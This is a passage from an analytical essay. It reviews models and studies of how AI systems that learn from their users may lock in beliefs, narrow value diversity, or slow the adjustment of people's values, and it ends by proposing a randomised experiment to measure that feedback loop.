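As printed, the theorem is about private beliefs, which must be a slip. The proof in the appendix is about the combined belief, and a private belief is only an average of someone's own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI reports. People in this model could therefore escape the error by going back to their own records.

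The theorem also doesn't show that the error is large. If a single measurement is typically off by 10, the final belief based on 100 people's early measurements would typically be off by only about 0.3. Lock-in is more dangerous if the early evidence shares a bias or if circumstances change later, because people then need new evidence to correct their beliefs, but new evidence hardly changes them.

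With a million users, weights just above 0.001 are enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow. For example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends. This decline in trust could remove the effect of size entirely. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the product is λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues did not estimate either weight for real users, so it is unclear which side of the threshold today's systems are on.

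### Values with no truth to recover

A moral realist could apply this model to values by treating experience and reflection as measurements of the moral truth. But on some anti-realist views, different people have different values to discover, so staying below the threshold is not enough to protect diversity.

Suppose that, based on their own experience, half the 100 users would give some value a weight of 20 out of 100, and the other half would give it 80. With both trust weights at 0.08, each person's combined belief depends 36% on her own experience and 64% on the average of everyone's, which is 50. The two halves settle at about 39 and 61, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 22. Above the threshold, everyone ends up close to 50.

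Some of this convergence could be good, because people may learn from one another through the AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. A person who moved from 20 to 39 because an apparently independent advisor disagreed with her might move back if she learned that the advisor was repeating its other users' views. Or she might decide that so many people's experience deserved some weight. The loop is harmful mainly because she can't make that choice without knowing where the advice came from.

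### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Their average opinion on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

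The instructions may explain part of this. Agents were told that the authority had expertise, asked for opinions of fewer than ten words, and required to take an unambiguous stance instead of answering that the issue was complex. Agents that are not allowed to express doubt have little reason to take a middle position. The simulation showed convergence, but it introduced no new evidence, so it could not test whether the agents' views had become hard to revise.

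For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used AI to list the concepts in people's messages and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity by the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, for example, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair contained 1,000 concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

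| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity over the whole period | Fell | Rose |
| Trend when a new version arrived | Turned downward at the one update studied | Turned downward at both updates |

We would expect the downward turns if each new version had learned from its users and then narrowed their interests further. But on several other measures of diversity, the turn at the second GPT-3.5 update was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither came from the main measure.

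The evidence has other limits. The measure records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so two users who ask about abortion look alike even if they hold opposite views. A new version of a chatbot may also change what people use it for, whether or not it learned anything from them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The models in the data are several generations old, and people now use AI systems that remember their users and carry out long tasks.

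### Why disagreement can last

In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, people generally end up agreeing, but real groups often don't. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) represents this lasting disagreement by assuming that people keep some attachment to their initial opinions however long they talk. Suppose two people start at 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. In each round, each takes the average of her own initial opinion and the other's current one. They settle at 4 and 6, where further averaging changes neither opinion. If they gave their initial opinions a weight of only 10%, they would settle at about 4.8 and 5.2.

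This model has more experimental support than most. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's assessment that the model is the only one of its kind tested in a sustained series of experiments with people.

People's attachment to their initial opinions preserves disagreement, but an AI system can still move everyone in the same direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to cases where AI rewrites people's messages or adds context to them. If a writing assistant made every message in the example sound one point higher than its author intended, the two people would settle at 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 6. The gap between them would stay the same, so a researcher who measured only diversity would miss the change.

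### An assistant that remembers past values

A personal assistant can also hold people back by remembering what they used to care about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an assistant of this kind. A person's values change in each step by

s × (neighbours' average − own values) + w × (best-suited values − own values) + α × (assistant's picture − own values),

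plus a small random amount. The best-suited values are those that would serve the person best in current conditions, and she learns about them from experience. The weights s, w and α set how strongly her neighbours, her experience and her assistant influence her. The assistant updates its picture of her by moving a fraction λ of the way towards her current values.

Suppose a person is at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, her neighbours average 0.6, conditions favour 0.8 and her assistant's estimate of her position is 0.4. With s and w at 0.05 and α at 0.1, her neighbours move her up by 0.005, her experience moves her up by 0.015 and her assistant moves her down by 0.01, so she ends the step at 0.51. With λ at 0.1, the assistant's estimate rises to 0.41.

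If conditions change at a steady rate, people eventually follow at the same speed but some distance behind. The distance is

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × drift,

where drift is how far the best-suited values move in each step. The assistant's picture trails the user by drift/λ, so it pulls her back by α times that amount. Experience has to make up for this pull as well as keep her moving, and it can do so only if she is further from the values that suit her. The table uses λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002.

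| AI influence (α) | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 |

An assistant that updates faster does less harm. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the lag from 0.24 to 0.08.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which is misleading because α measures how strongly an assistant pulls people towards its picture of their past. They acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a type of AI influence. Their finding that utility falls as alignment strength rises doesn't mean that an assistant does harm by serving its user's values well. For example, an assistant that helped someone try a new way of life because she wanted to might have a low α.

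The model also assumes that people are better off if they keep up with changing conditions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this could be wrong if, for example, a society is abandoning human rights. An attachment to past values would then be useful.

The model also does not produce lock-in in the strictest sense. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of a sudden shock always fade, if sometimes slowly. With the values in the table, people close half the gap after a shock in about 14 steps without AI influence and about 80 steps with α at 0.5. People may also keep using an assistant that slows their adjustment, because in the model they judge it by how well it matches their current values. If its values are out of date in the same way as theirs, it will seem to suit them well.

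The delay gets worse if institutions follow public opinion, because outdated values then slow the change in conditions too. If institutions respond to opinion as strongly as people learn from experience, conditions would change at half their original speed without AI influence, and at a seventh of their original speed with α at 0.5.

### How subgroups lose their values

Tomašev and colleagues also prove a theorem about communities that need different values. If conditions are stable, strong social influence moves everyone's values towards the average, even when the average suits nobody. The personal assistants don't cause this loss, because once people's values stop changing, each assistant's picture of its user's values comes to match them and no longer shifts them.

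The result changes if the assistants also reflect a fixed set of values that their developer chose. Suppose one community does best at +1, another at −1, and the developer's values are at 0. The table shows where the communities settle when w is 0.05 and the pull between them and the pull towards the developer's values are each either 0 or 0.05.

| | No pull towards the developer's values | Pull towards the developer's values |
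|---|---|---|
| No contact between communities | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Contact between communities | +0.33 and −0.33 | +0.25 and −0.25 |

The difference between the communities can therefore halve even if they never meet. This is closer to the worry about shared advisors than the lag is, because assistants can keep a separate memory for each user and still share a developer's priorities.

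### Should AI systems learn faster or slower?

The two models describe different dangers.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | One that everyone consults | One for each person |
| What people are looking for | The same fixed truth | Values that suit their conditions |
| Direct influence between people | None | Yes |
| Source of the problem | People and the AI count the same evidence repeatedly | The AI pulls people towards their past values |
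| Does an error fade? | Not above the threshold | Yes, but sometimes slowly |

Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that learn quickly from their users, but this remedy for one problem may worsen the other. In Qiu and colleagues' model, an AI that gives its users' beliefs more weight is more likely to cross the threshold.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, an economics paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), supports the second concern. It adds a shared AI to DeGroot's model, in a population made up of a majority and a minority whose members listen mostly to their own group. The AI trains on people's current beliefs and reports a weighted average back to them. Developers rarely know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on AI, so the economists looked for training weights that would improve learning across a range of possible societies. Such weights exist if the AI updates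 slowly. If it updates quickly, there are practically none, because it keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced.

If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in the AI's training data always makes learning worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only when the groups are moderately separate.

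These results suggest that a personal assistant should update quickly and a shared advisor slowly. The economists also found that several local AI systems, each specialising in a topic, always improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic. But they assume that only one group has evidence about each topic and that its local system trains on that group alone, which builds in a large advantage for local systems. On questions of value, it is often unclear whose experience is relevant.

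People may also add less to shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what others can learn. Accurate personal advice gives them less reason to make the effort. Each person may make better decisions today, but shared knowledge shrinks and can eventually disappear. In the model, people can therefore be worse off in the long run with extremely accurate advice than with moderately accurate advice.

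This theory is about knowledge, but something similar could happen to values. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to miss a family funeral may get a good answer and never discuss the question with her relatives. She and her relatives then don't hear each other's reasons.

### What pushes the other way?

Several factors could weaken the loop. People check facts and have experiences that no model has shaped, and models can learn from sources other than human opinion, such as computer-checked proofs. Users may also find more varied uses for AI over time, which might explain why diversity rose among GPT-3.5 users. The model of changing norms leaves out new generations, who have no past values for an assistant to remember.

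Competition between AI companies may even drive models apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which American Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. Depending on the type of model, the trained pairs gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagreed. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, but on average they followed party lines in every run.

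In a smaller test, the two models disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Separate feedback may therefore preserve diversity across a population while narrowing what each audience hears, as like-minded discussion groups can. Pooled feedback gives everyone a similar advisor, which is what Qiu and colleagues worry about. The 90% audiences were deliberately extreme, so the test shows what sorting could do but doesn't measure how much has already happened.

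### An experiment to measure the loop

Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials with their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To isolate the loop, researchers would need to vary what the model learns from as well as whether people use it.

Researchers could randomly assign many separate communities to one of three conditions for a year. Some would use a model that never changes. Others would use one that researchers regularly retrain on the community's own conversations. The rest would use a model retrained just as often on conversations from people outside the experiment. Both retrained models would change over time, but only the one retrained on its own community's conversations would learn from text it had influenced. If the diversity of values fell further in those communities than in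 the others, the feedback loop between people and model would be the likely cause.

The researchers should ask people privately about their values and reasons, because the subjects people raise with a chatbot are a poor guide to either. At the end, they could give everyone unfamiliar arguments and see who still changes their mind. They could also tell a random half of the members how their model was trained. If those members then became less confident in the views they shared with the model, they had probably been treating its agreement as independent evidence.
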